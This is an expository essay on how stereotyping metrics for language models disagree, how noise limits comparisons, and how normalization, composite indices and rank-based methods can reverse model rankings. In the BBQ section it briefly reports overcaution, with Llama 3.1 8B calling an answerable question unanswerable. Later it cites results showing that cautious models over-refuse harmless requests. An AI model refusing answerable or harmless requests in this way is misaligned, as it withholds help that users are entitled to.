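Berrayana and colleagues used the same list of nationalities for every method, but each method has its own prompts, so they can't separate the effect of the metric from that of the task. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by keeping the formulas fixed and changing only the task. Its short test gives a model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compares the probabilities of male and female words coming next. In the longer tasks, the model writes a bedtime story about a child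 who grows up to be an accountant, a profile of an accountant who uses an AI product, or a short paragraph for someone learning English. Each task covers 40 occupations, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female ones.

Three formulas summarize the results. Neutrality is the average size of the gap between male and female texts, ignoring direction. Skew is the average tilt towards men. The stereotype score is the average tilt towards whichever gender dominates the occupation. The formulas can give different scores for the same texts. A model that made every character male would score 1 on both neutrality and skew, the worst possible result, but 0 on stereotype, because the male-dominated and female-dominated occupations would cancel out.

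These are the rank correlations between the short test and the longer tasks (a negative value means that the two tend to put the models in opposite orders):

| Task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The nine correlations between the short test and the longer tasks average 0.12. The longer tasks also correlated weakly with one another, with averages between 0.04 and 0.18. A developer who used the short test to choose the least biased of three Llama-2 models would have picked the right one for the longer tasks in three cases out of nine, no better than guessing. Lum and colleagues conclude that evaluations should be specific to a use, and they warn that a teacher couldn't choose a model even from the results of their own English exercises.

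### Differences in the data

Two benchmarks can share a name and a scoring rule but contain different stereotypes. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) studies this in the gender items of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Both consist of sentence pairs, such as "It was his wife's duty to wash the dishes" and the same sentence about a husband. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50 is neutral.

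Zakizadeh and Pilehvar scored 19 models, all versions of four older BERT-family models, some of them debiased. With the original sentences, the two benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.33. An annotator then used the catalogue of faults by Blodgett and colleagues to remove or repair faulty items. This left 410 pairs and raised the correlation to 0.45. Finally, they sorted the pairs into four types of stereotype and gave each type equal weight, which raised the correlation to 0.67.

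| Type of stereotype | Share of StereoSet | Share of CrowS-Pairs | Correlation within the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 22.9% | 7.0% | 0.79 |
| Attitudes and beliefs | 43.5% | 34.8% | 0.48 |
| Roles and behaviours | 22.0% | 53.5% | 0.30 |
| Physical characteristics | 11.7% | 4.7% | 0.51 |

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that the mix of stereotypes explains much of the disagreement. Their breakdown suggests it can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the benchmarks would agree well within each type of stereotype, but the correlation is only 0.30 on roles and behaviours, the largest type in CrowS-Pairs. The balanced scores give that type less weight and personality traits more. CrowS-Pairs has only about 13 pairs on personality and 9 on physical characteristics, so these 22 or so pairs determine half of its balanced score.

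The increase is also uncertain. With about 19 models, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.75, and one of 0.67 from about 0.3 to 0.86. A second way of computing sentence probabilities gave the same pattern with lower correlations (0.29, 0.35 and 0.57). This provides some reassurance, although it used the same models and sentences.

In the largest study of agreement so far, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its designers said it measured, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They then tested for convergent validity and for discriminant validity, which requires benchmarks for different concepts to agree less than benchmarks for the same concept.

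Bias benchmarks had poor convergent validity. Their correlations with one another varied widely, and many were near or below zero. To find out why, Desai and colleagues looked at benchmarks with separate scores for race and gender. Scores from the same benchmark for different groups correlated far more strongly than scores from different benchmarks for the same group, with an average difference in correlation of 0.72. The difference was 0.66 for models released before October 2024 and 0.78 for later ones, so it doesn't seem to be limited to older models. If gender bias were one consistent property of a model, two benchmarks' gender scores should instead agree better than one benchmark's gender and race scores.

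The format of a test has a similar effect. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as well as sharing a concept. The clearest divide was between tests scored by a language model and all the others. The analysis did not include bias benchmarks, but the result suggests they could have the same problem. For example, two sentiment metrics might agree because they use the same classifier, regardless of what the texts contain.

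### Noise

Even two perfect metrics for the same construct would disagree somewhat if their scores contained random error. Psychologists have a standard formula for this effect:

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two metrics. A metric's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models. If half of the variation on each metric is noise, a true correlation of 1 produces an observed correlation of 0.5.

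With about 187 pairs in CrowS-Pairs, random variation in the choice of sentences gives each model's score a standard error of about 3.7 points, slightly more than the 3.6-point standard deviation among the 19 models' scores. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because every model was tested on the same sentences and an unusual sentence may shift all their scores together. Even so, a different set of equally good sentences could change the ranking.

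Noise makes the nationality ranking by sentiment distance less credible than the gender ranking. Berrayana and colleagues put 31 nationalities into ten templates, so if a model answers each prompt once, each nationality has about ten scores. If a model treated all nationalities identically and its scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, two nationalities would still be about 0.14 apart on average. But the metric uses the most distant of the 465 possible pairs, and chance alone would put that pair at least 0.37 apart. Gender has only two groups, with roughly 150 prompts each, and chance would put them about 0.04 apart on average.

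Berrayana and colleagues present the results as z-scores, which show how many standard deviations each model is from the five-model average. This makes it hard to tell when the differences between models are small. Five models with distances from 0.101 to 0.105 would get the same z-scores as five with distances from 0.1 to 0.5 if the relative spacing were the same.

The number of models also limits what a study can establish. These are the smallest rank correlations that a conventional two-sided 5% test could distinguish from zero:

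| Study | Models compared | Smallest detectable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Berrayana and colleagues | 5 | 1.00 |
| Lum and colleagues (short test against longer tasks) | 7 | 0.79 |
| Zakizadeh and Pilehvar | 19 | 0.46 |
| Desai and colleagues | 53 | 0.27 |

With five models, only perfect agreement would count as significant. Lum and colleagues tested nine models, but could run the short test on only seven because the companies behind the other two didn't provide the word probabilities it requires. With seven models, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily produce the values in their table. They rightly conclude that nothing yet justifies using the short test as a stand-in for the longer tasks, but their results can't show that the two are unrelated. A separate check on the Llama-2 models supports their conclusion: across individual occupations, the short test still had little correlation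 with the longer tasks, even after they averaged the results over ten wordings. The figures for larger studies are also optimistic, because models from the same family resemble one another and provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families when they calculated margins of error.

A lack of variation between models can also hide agreement between metrics. Desai and colleagues stopped collecting BOLD's race and gender results because the models' scores hardly differed, and later excluded a test of agreement with stereotypes for the same reason. If every model gets nearly the same score, the ranking is mostly noise and can't correlate well with any other. The largest study of agreement therefore provides little evidence about metrics for open-ended text, the kind in the case study.

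### Metrics that measure something else

Some disagreements arise because a metric doesn't measure bias well. BBQ includes ambiguous questions, where the passage doesn't contain the answer and the model should say so, and questions that the passage does answer. In one example of the second kind, the passage describes a British friend who was rude to everyone at a party, and the question asks who was rude. Llama 3.1 8B responded that the question wasn't answerable, which BBQ counts as wrong, while Mistral Large named the British friend. Excessive caution lowered Llama's accuracy, although it's hard to see a stereotype in its response.

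Desai and colleagues found the same weakness across their 53 models. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A model can get a BBQ question wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly. This matters because developers rely on BBQ accuracy, which was the only bias benchmark for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the releases Desai and colleagues checked.

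Their other example is DecodingTrust-Fair, a test that can penalize a model for knowledge. The model is given a list of a person's attributes, including race and gender, and predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The test measures the gap between groups in how often the model predicts a high income. A model that has learned more about real patterns of inequality may predict a larger gap and get a worse score. Scores on the test correlated negatively with knowledge benchmarks, and more strongly than with bias benchmarks.

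Using a language model as the judge has its own problems. When asked why men are obsessed with sports, Flan-T5-XL answered "They are competitive", and the judge gave it 7 out of 10, which counts as unbiased. A Llama model's longer answer about historical, social and psychological factors got 5, which counts as biased. Berrayana and colleagues suspect that the judge reacted to the word "obsession". The judge was also one of the five models being ranked, so it rated its own answers as well as those of the other four.

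Pandey and Chhetri (2026) appear to provide a clear case of two valid metrics that measure different behaviour. They wrote more than 2,400 pairs of English sentences about gender, ethnicity and caste in Nepal. One pair sets the claim that Dalits may not enter temples against the claim that temples welcome all castes. Seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, rated their agreement with each sentence from 0 to 100. The ratings favoured the stereotype in 36% to 43% of pairs, depending on the sampling settings. The models also continued the opening words of each stereotyped sentence, and 74% to 75.5% of the continuations counted as stereotypical. The two results correlated weakly and often negatively.

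The authors interpret this as a gap between what models endorse and what they write, but a flaw in the completion metric could produce the same result. The prompt is the first six tokens of the stereotyped sentence. If each token is a word, the prompt for the temple example is "In Nepal, Dalits are not allowed", which already contains most of the stereotype. The metric then compares the wording of the continuation with both sentences, and a natural continuation will tend to resemble the sentence the prompt was taken from.

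The published numbers also conflict with the stated rule. A continuation counts as stereotypical only if its similarity to the stereotyped sentence is above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 74% of continuations met that condition, the average similarity would have to be at least 0.52, but the reported average is about 0.22. Pandey and Chhetri must have used a different rule for at least one of the two figures. They caution that the two rates aren't directly comparable in size. The weak correlation between those rates is also hard to interpret until someone repeats the test with neutral prompts and a clear scoring rule.

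### What a low correlation shows

When two metrics have a low correlation, one can't stand in for the other. A developer who chooses a model by its BBQ score can't assume that its stories will be less stereotyped. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar add that a low bias score on one benchmark doesn't prove that a model is fair, because another benchmark might reveal biases that the first one missed.

Both metrics may still be valid. Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.42 between tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they avoid refusing harmless ones. Both kinds of test appear to work as intended. Cautious models do well on the first kind and badly on the second, which is why researchers introduced the second. Similarly, doctors assess newborns with the Apgar score, which combines five signs of health that don't have to correlate with one another. Flattering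 clichés and hostile language might likewise be parts of stereotyping that vary independently.

Whether two metrics should agree depends on what their designers set out to measure. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar argue that benchmarks with similar aims and methods, as StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs have, should give consistent results. Marked words and sentiment distance lack that similarity, so low agreement between them would not be surprising. For many other benchmarks, it is unclear whether results should agree because, as Desai and colleagues point out, the designers never precisely defined the concept they were measuring.

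A correlation between metrics also depends on what is being compared. Two metrics might agree on which models are worst but disagree on which sentences or groups are most affected, or the reverse, so one kind of correlation cannot replace the other. Lum and colleagues compared models and occupations, while Pandey and Chhetri asked whether agreement with a stereotype predicts a stereotypical continuation for the same sentence.

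### Why a high correlation would not give a common unit

Even if future metrics ranked models identically, we might not be able to convert a score on one into a score on another. Suppose five models have 2, 5, 9, 14 and 20 marked words and sentiment distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30. The rank correlation is 1, but going from 9 marked words to 14 adds 0.01 to the distance, while going from 14 to 20 adds 0.26. A model with 17 marked words would probably have a distance between 0.04 and 0.30, but the ranking can't narrow that range.

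StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs can score the same model differently, even though they use the same scoring rule and 50 means neutral on both. ALBERT-large, one of the 19 models, scored 50.3 on CrowS-Pairs, which is almost neutral, and 62.2 on StereoSet, a clear preference for stereotypes. Balancing the types of stereotype raised the correlation between the benchmarks, but ALBERT-large still scored 51.7 on CrowS-Pairs and 61.0 on StereoSet.

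A strong correlation may also have a cause unrelated to stereotyping. General ability improves scores on many benchmarks at once, and Desai and colleagues note that their tests of whether concepts are distinct don't correct for general ability. BBQ accuracy rises with scores on reasoning tests, but that doesn't put the two on the same scale.

The 0.67 correlation between the balanced benchmarks can be used to predict one score from the other, but not to convert between them. If this is treated as an ordinary linear correlation, a model one standard deviation above average on CrowS-Pairs has a predicted StereoSet score 0.67 standard deviations above average. Predicting back from that StereoSet score gives only 0.45 standard deviations above average on CrowS-Pairs, whereas converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit and back returns the original value.

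## Rescaling and averaging metrics into one score

Auditors often want a single figure for each model, even though no formula converts one metric into another. They usually normalize the metrics, which means rescaling them to a shared range or spread, and then average them into a composite score. Normalization removes the units, but how the auditor rescales the metrics determines how much change in one counts as equal to a given change in another.

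### Three ways to normalize

Let $x$ be a model's result on one metric. The three common methods are min-max scaling, z-scores and distance from an ideal value:

$$\text{min-max}=\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}},\qquad z=\frac{x-\bar{x}}{s},\qquad \text{distance from ideal}=\frac{|x-x^*|}{R}$$

Here $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest results among the models tested, and $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of those results. $x^*$ is the ideal result, and $R$ is a fixed number, such as the largest possible distance from the ideal.

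Each formula subtracts one number and divides by another. The subtraction shifts all the models' scores equally if the models all lie on the same side of the ideal, so only the divisors affect the order of the averages. With equal weights, one marked word counts as much as a sentiment distance of *k*, where *k* is the divisor for distance over the divisor for marked words. Suppose model A has 14 marked words and a distance of 0.02, while model B has 3 marked words and a distance of 0.15. Their averages tie when *k* is about 0.012, and A ranks better when *k* is lower.

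If A and B are the only models, min-max scaling gives each of them a 1 on one metric and a 0 on the other, so both average 0.5. The same happens with any two models that each win on one metric, however large or small the gaps are. A third model breaks the tie:

| Models compared | Value of one marked word in distance | Average for A | Average for B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.012 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
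| A, B and D (40 words, 0.02) | 0.0035 | 0.149 | 0.5 | A |
| A, B and E (3 words, 0.60) | 0.053 | 0.5 | 0.112 | B |

Adding model D widens the range of marked words from 11 to 37, so each word counts for less in the combined score. Adding model E has the same effect on distance, whose range widens from 0.13 to 0.58. Models A and B have not changed, and a developer who wanted A to win could add a model with many marked words to the comparison.

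Z-scores have the same problem. A beats B with a score of −0.52 to B's 0.19 when D is included, but B beats A with −0.57 to A's 0.23 when E is included. Using z-scores assumes that a typical difference between models matters equally on every metric, while min-max scaling assumes that the gap between the best and worst models does. Both assumptions are doubtful when the models hardly differ on a metric. If every model's distance were between 0.010 and 0.014, a spread that could easily be noise with 1,000 continuations per prompt, min-max scaling would still stretch those distances from 0 to 1 and give that spread as much weight as the difference between 3 and 40 marked words.

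Distance from an ideal value doesn't depend on the other models. Zero is the natural ideal for both metrics, but the auditor still has to choose $R$. If the auditor divides by the largest possible values (1 for the distance and, for example, a vocabulary of 1,000 for marked words), A averages 0.017 and B averages 0.077, so A is better. If the auditor instead takes 50 marked words as the worst plausible result, A averages 0.150 and B averages 0.105, so B is better. When no model comes near a metric's theoretical maximum, dividing by that maximum means the metric hardly affects the average.

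### Compensation

Averaging lets a good result on one metric offset a bad result on another. In *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) give the example of two countries measured on two indicators from 0 to 1, where higher is better. One country scores 0.5 on both indicators, while the other scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.5, although the second country has the lowest possible score on one indicator.

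The generalized mean lets an analyst adjust how much compensation to allow:

$$M_p=\left(\frac{x_1^p+\dots+x_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$ this is the arithmetic mean, and as $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. For wellbeing, a lower $p$ penalizes unbalanced results more heavily. For stereotyping metrics, where lower is better, it does the opposite:

| Formula | Model with 0.5 and 0.5 | Model with 0 and 1 |
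|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean ($p$ near 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Arithmetic mean ($p=1$) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Root mean square ($p=2$) | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Worst result ($p$ very large) | 0.5 | 1 |

Under the geometric mean, the model with the worst possible result on one metric gets a perfect overall score. An auditor who doesn't want pleasant language to make up for a long list of clichés needs a $p$ above 1.

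### The geometric mean

The equally weighted geometric mean has the major advantage of needing no normalization. It ranks models by the product of their results, so it puts A ahead of B in any units. The economists Udo Ebert and Heinz Welsch made this argument for environmental indices in 2004. Adding a third model can't reverse the order either.

The auditor still has to choose weights, which become exponents in a geometric mean. A stays ahead of B as long as marked words get less than about 57% of the weight. With equal weights, doubling the number of marked words worsens the score exactly as much as doubling the distance, whether the distance goes from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.4 to 0.8.

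This independence from units requires every metric to be positive and have a true zero. Signed sentiment scores don't meet this condition, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one. Adding a constant makes all the scores positive, but the ranking then depends on the constant. Suppose one model has 10 marked words and an average unpleasantness of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, while another has 25 marked words and an average of −0.5. If the auditor adds 1 to the unpleasantness scores, the products are 15 and 12.5, so the second model ranks better. If the auditor instead converts the scores to a scale from 1 to 9, the products are 70 and 75, so the first ranks better.

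Noise in the distances also distorts the geometric mean. Chance alone keeps distances above zero, so with 1,000 continuations per prompt, two perfectly fair models could easily get 0.010 and 0.020. The geometric mean would treat the second model as twice as bad on this metric, so it would only tie with the first if it had half as many marked words. A distance of exactly zero would give a model a perfect composite score however many marked words it had.

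An auditor could avoid that last problem by converting each result into a score where higher is better, such as 1 minus the normalized result. The auditor must then choose a maximum for each metric, and that choice again determines whether A or B ranks higher. With a maximum of 1,000 marked words, the geometric means are 0.98 for A and 0.92 for B, so A ranks higher. With a maximum of 50, they are 0.84 and 0.89, so B ranks higher.

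### The Bias Index and Fairness Score

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, has a standard for rating the fairness of AI systems, which OpenGov Asia lists as TEC 57050:2023. It uses two composites that Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022) proposed in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*. The Bias Index covers one protected attribute, such as gender, and the Fairness Score covers the whole system:

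$$BI_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(M_{ij}-M'_j\right)^2},\qquad FS=1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}BI_i^2}$$

$M_{ij}$ is the result on metric $j$ for attribute $i$, $M'_j$ is the ideal result, $n$ is the number of metrics, and $m$ is the number of attributes. The ideal is 0 for metrics that subtract one group's rate from another's and 1 for metrics that divide one rate by the other. A Fairness Score of at least 0.9 counts as fair.

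The standard focuses on systems that make predictions from tables of data, such as predictions of credit risk. In *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025) write that the Fairness Score lets people evaluate a system "at a glance". They propose extending the standard to language models, with tests that include sentiment analysis.

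The formula has no explicit weights and doesn't rescale anything, so a deviation of 0.1 counts equally on every metric. Applied directly to marked words and sentiment distance, it would produce Fairness Scores of −8.9 for A and −1.1 for B, almost entirely because of the word counts. An extended standard would therefore have to choose how to normalize counts.

Treating the metrics equally causes problems even with the original set. Agarwal and colleagues tested the score on data about which health insurance customers would be interested in vehicle insurance. Their figures imply that about 10.4% of the women and 13.8% of the men were interested. The difference between these rates is 0.034, where the ideal is 0, while their ratio is 0.25 away from its ideal of 1. Both metrics compare the same two percentages, but the ratio accounts for 98% of the squared deviation across all five metrics. The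 Fairness Score is 0.888, just below the cut-off, but would be 0.981 without the ratio. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there is no significant gender bias in the data.

Their results on German credit data are an example of compensation. After they resampled the training data so that men and women had equal rates of good credit, the Fairness Score rose from 0.896 to 0.914, which turned a fail into a pass. But two gaps between men and women in the model's predictions also grew. The gap in how often the model recognized good credit risks went from 0.068 to 0.089, and the gap in how often it mistook bad risks for good ones went from 0.133 to 0.167.

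The score rose mainly because two of the five metrics describe the training data, where resampling had removed the differences. Another metric averages the two prediction gaps, which had opposite signs after resampling and partly cancelled out. On the three prediction metrics alone, the score would have fallen from 0.896 to 0.888. The test set had only about 150 people, so the wider gaps may be noise, but the composite would have hidden them either way.

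Agarwal and colleagues chose a tolerance of 10%, which gives the cut-off of 0.9. They cite an American employment rule that allows a 20% shortfall, and they say the tolerance should depend on the use. Other papers have adopted their numbers, including *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026). A tolerance of 0.1 for the composite is looser than a tolerance of 0.1 for each metric. With one attribute and five metrics, a system can pass with one metric 0.22 away from its ideal if the other four are perfect.

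The choice of ideal values can also distort the score. Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026), in *Nishpaksh*, present a tool that implements the Indian standard, but they take the ideal values from a baseline model trained to be fair instead of using 0 and 1. That model's rates of favourable predictions differed by 0.187 between groups, compared with 0.106 for a model they trained to show racial bias. On the five metrics they published, the racially biased model's Bias Index works out to 0.20, while a model with no gaps would get a worse score of 0.38. They also divide the privileged group's rate by the other group's, instead of the reverse. For the insurance data, this change alone would lower the Fairness Score from 0.888 to 0.851.

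### The IRIS score

*Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines 60 metrics into a score called IRIS for models that both interpret and generate images. The metrics cover three aspects of fairness: equal treatment of groups, accuracy about real-world demographics, and how well a model handles counter-stereotypical prompts and evidence. Each aspect has one score for interpreting images and one for generating them.

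Zhao and colleagues first normalize each metric so that zero is ideal. They divide a metric with a known maximum by that maximum, and replace an unbounded penalty $P$ with $\log(1+P)$ so that extreme values don't dominate. They then compute the model's distance from the ideal and convert it into a score:

$$M=\sqrt{u_1^2+\dots+u_n^2},\qquad \text{score}=S\,e^{-KM}$$

The $u$ values are the normalized metrics, and $S$ and $K$ are constants. Squaring gives large deviations extra weight, which limits how much good results can offset bad ones. Zhao and colleagues prefer this method to an average, which can hide critical failures, and to the worst single result, which they consider too sensitive. They also advise against z-scores because these change with the set of models tested.

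The logarithm reduces the effect of extreme values, but the result still depends on the unit. A penalty of 0.1 becomes 0.095, while the same penalty expressed as 10% becomes 2.40. For models A and B, treating the number of marked words as an unbounded penalty gives total distances of 2.71 and 1.39, so B scores better. Treating the marked words as a share of a 1,000-word vocabulary gives distances of 0.024 and 0.150, so A scores better.

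IRIS has no explicit weights, but overlap among its metrics has the same effect. Seven of the 60 metrics measure the demographic balance of the same generated images, by gender, age, skin tone and every combination of these, so an imbalance in gender counts several times.

Zhao and colleagues tuned $S$ and $K$ by hand so that the median of the seven models they tested would score about 60. A perfect model scores $S$, which is 85 for generating images from counter-stereotypical prompts and 58,000 for equal representation in generated images. A score of 60 is therefore 71% of the maximum on the first scale and 0.1% on the second. Equal scores on the two scales mean only that a model ranks about equally well among the original seven, so the scores still depend on other models through the constants. The conversion preserves the order of models on each score but can exaggerate the gaps between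 them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and also publish the distances.

The overall score is even harder to interpret. Bagel, the best model, scored 95.9 overall, although its highest score on any of the six parts was 82.6. Show-o scored higher than UniWorld-V1 on five of the six parts but lower overall, at 60.0 compared with 64.4. Show-o's total distance from the ideal, worked backwards from the published constants, is also smaller, at 2.79 compared with 3.11. The overall score must therefore involve some scaling that the published formulas don't include.

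### The Fairness Disagreement Index

Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, uses normalization for a different purpose. His Fairness Disagreement Index measures how much several metrics disagree about which groups a system treats worse. It applies min-max scaling to each metric across groups, then combines two quantities for every pair of metrics $i$ and $j$:

$$FDI=\text{average over pairs of }\left[\alpha D_{ij}+(1-\alpha)R_{ij}\right]$$

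$D_{ij}$ is the average difference between the groups' normalized values, and $R_{ij}$ is the average difference between their ranks. Alsayed set the weight $\alpha$ to 0.5 and left other values for future work. With these equal weights, $R_{ij}$ can contribute more to the score than $D_{ij}$, because $D_{ij}$ can't exceed 1, while $R_{ij}$ can reach 2 with four groups and 4 with eight.

He tested the index on two face recognition models, with people sorted into four groups by the first letter of their names. The index was between 0.99 and 1.14, which he interprets as substantial disagreement. But the formula doesn't account for high accuracy being good and a high error rate being bad. In one set of results he reports, accuracy falls steadily from group A to group D while both kinds of error rise, so all three metrics rank the groups in the same order, from best to worst. The index for those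 results is 0.91 if the analyst ranks all three metrics from low to high, but 0.02 if the analyst first reverses accuracy so that higher always means worse. The high published values may therefore partly reflect the direction of the scales.

Alsayed also defines a Wasserstein distance between groups' scores but leaves it out of the index because of "differences in scale and interpretation". Min-max scaling could have put the distance on a range from 0 to 1, like the other metrics, but its meaning would still have differed.

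### The case for a single score

Supporters of composites argue that people need a figure they can use. Agarwal and colleagues point out that different users may choose different fairness metrics, which makes it hard to compare or certify systems. da Silva Vieira and colleagues write that a single index helps to track progress, compare countries and communicate results, although it is hard to build well. A composite can also make value judgments explicit. If an auditor publishes the weights, critics can dispute them, whereas a reader who weighs several metrics informally may never say how much each one matters.

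The metrics in a composite also don't need to agree with one another. A composite can follow what da Silva Vieira and colleagues call a formative model, in which the indicators together define the construct, as they do in the Apgar score. The difficulty is deciding how much each indicator should count.

Statistical methods can't settle how much each metric should count. Principal component analysis, a common way to derive weights from data, gives more weight to metrics that vary a lot and are correlated with each other, and it can give a metric a negative weight. When da Silva Vieira and colleagues tested it on ten invented countries, the country with the worst possible environmental results ranked first, because the environmental indicators tended to move in the opposite direction from the social ones. Another method gives each country whichever weights make it look best. Applied to A and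 B, it could give marked words no weight for A and sentiment distance no weight for B, and both would rank first.

People affected by the system can help choose the weights instead. In multi-criteria mapping, an interview method that da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe, each participant weights every criterion and gives every option an optimistic and a pessimistic score. Participants can also exclude an option that fails a minimum standard. The range of weights shows how far the participants agree, but the interviews take considerable effort and are hard to repeat across countries.

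Whoever chooses the weights can then test how much the weights matter. The OECD's 2008 handbook on composite indicators recommends sensitivity analysis, recalculating the results with other reasonable choices of metrics, normalization, weights and formula. da Silva Vieira and colleagues advise reporting the range of ranks that each item receives. They also suggest comparing a balanced set of results with a lopsided one that has the same average, to see how far a formula lets high scores offset low ones. The outcome of this comparison depends on where the scale starts. Under one index, the lopsided set scores 90% as high as the balanced one on the original scale from 70 to 130, but 62% as high when the scale starts at zero.

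Zhao and colleagues ran some of these tests on IRIS. Changing weights by 10% barely changed the ranking of models, with rank correlations above 0.96. Removing any one of the 60 metrics gave a correlation of at least 0.93, which means at most two swaps between neighbours among the seven models. This is good evidence that no single metric determines the ranking. But a 10% change is small compared with the disagreements people might have about values, and these tests kept the normalization and the distance formula fixed.

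Sometimes the choice of formula makes little difference. da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared the arithmetic mean with 16 other methods on their invented countries, and 13 of the 16 had rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.99 with it. Countries with unbalanced results changed rank the most. The researchers conclude that the simplest transparent method is adequate when indicators mostly rise and fall together and the rankings are stable.

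Stereotyping metrics rarely meet that condition, since studies have found weak correlations between many bias metrics. A and B are an extreme case because each can come first or second under defensible choices. When ranks vary that widely, da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend questioning whether a composite is justified. If an organization still publishes one, they advise explaining the values behind the formula and showing the range of ranks and the separate metrics alongside the composite.

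## Combining results without a common scale

Every composite score depends on a choice about how much of one metric is equivalent to a given amount of another. An auditor who doesn't want to make that choice can use only each metric's ranking of the models, or set a separate limit for each metric. These methods avoid adding marked words to sentiment distances, but they have their own drawbacks.

### Dominance

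One model dominates another if it is no worse on any metric and better on at least one. Model A, with 14 marked words and a sentiment distance of 0.02, dominates a model with 16 marked words and a distance of 0.03, so A ranks ahead at any exchange rate between the two metrics.

Dominance can't rank model A against model B, which has 3 marked words and a distance of 0.15. Such cases become more common as the auditor adds metrics. If the metrics were unrelated, one of two models would dominate the other half the time with two metrics, a quarter with three, and one time in 512 with ten. Real bias metrics often correlate only weakly, so dominance will leave many pairs unranked.

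Dominance can still shorten a list of models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval*, Schwöbel, Franceschi and colleagues (2024) present Amazon's evaluation toolkit and use it to choose among seven anonymized models for answering questions. The three most accurate models had toxicity scores of at most 0.53, while the other four scored at least 0.88. Those four were worse on both measures, so dominance eliminates them. Of the two finalists, one was more accurate and the other less toxic (0.07 compared with 0.47), and Schwöbel and colleagues leave the choice between them to the user.

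Noise can hide dominance. If A had a distance of 0.021 and a rival had 0.020, A wouldn't dominate the rival even if A had far fewer marked words. An auditor can avoid this by treating differences smaller than the sampling error as ties.

The method also assumes that lower is better on every metric. A model that wrote the same irrelevant text about everyone would have almost no marked words or sentiment distance, so it would dominate most useful models. Including a measure of text quality prevents this.

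### Borda counts and win rates

The Borda count turns each metric's ranking of the models into points. A model gets one point for every model it beats on a metric and half a point for every tie, and the auditor adds up its points across metrics. The mean win rate, which the test suite HELM uses, is the share of these comparisons that a model wins, and it produces the same ranking as the Borda count.

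Neither method depends on units, but both depend on which other models are in the comparison. Models D (40 marked words, 0.02) and E (3 marked words, 0.60), which reversed the order of A and B under min-max scaling, do the same here:

| Models compared | Points for A | Points for B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| A, B and D | 2.5 | 2 | A |
| A, B and E | 2 | 2.5 | B |

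A dominates D, and B dominates E, so nobody would choose either of the added models. But whether A or B ranks higher still depends on D and E.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in HELM's results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They ranked 15 models on world history by accuracy, response time and answer length. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude-3-Opus from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed ranking but not GPT-3.5's. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

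Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, searched for models whose addition would disturb a ranking the most. They took the top fifth of the models on each of eleven leaderboards, including HELM's fairness leaderboard, and added models from the rest. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one top model moved by half the length of the ranking or more. These results are close to worst cases, and ordinary additions would usually change a ranking less. Leaderboards whose tasks disagreed more also tended to be less stable, so rankings that combine stereotyping metrics may be unstable because those metrics often disagree.

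Ranks also discard the size of differences. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) note in *Vote'n'Rank* that the Borda count treats the step from first to second place as equal to the step from second to third. If five models have distances between 0.010 and 0.014, the last gets four points fewer than the first, even though the gap may be noise. It would also get four points fewer if the distances ran from 0.01 to 0.60.

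Other ways of counting ranks give different results. Rofin and colleagues used several rules to re-rank the 30 entries on GLUE, an older set of language tests, and the human baseline rose up to 13 places above its position under the ordinary average. Two of the rules put it second because they reward first places, and people did best on several tasks. In another experiment, they added entries one at a time in random order, which changed the Borda ranking about eight times on average but never changed the ranking by average raw score.

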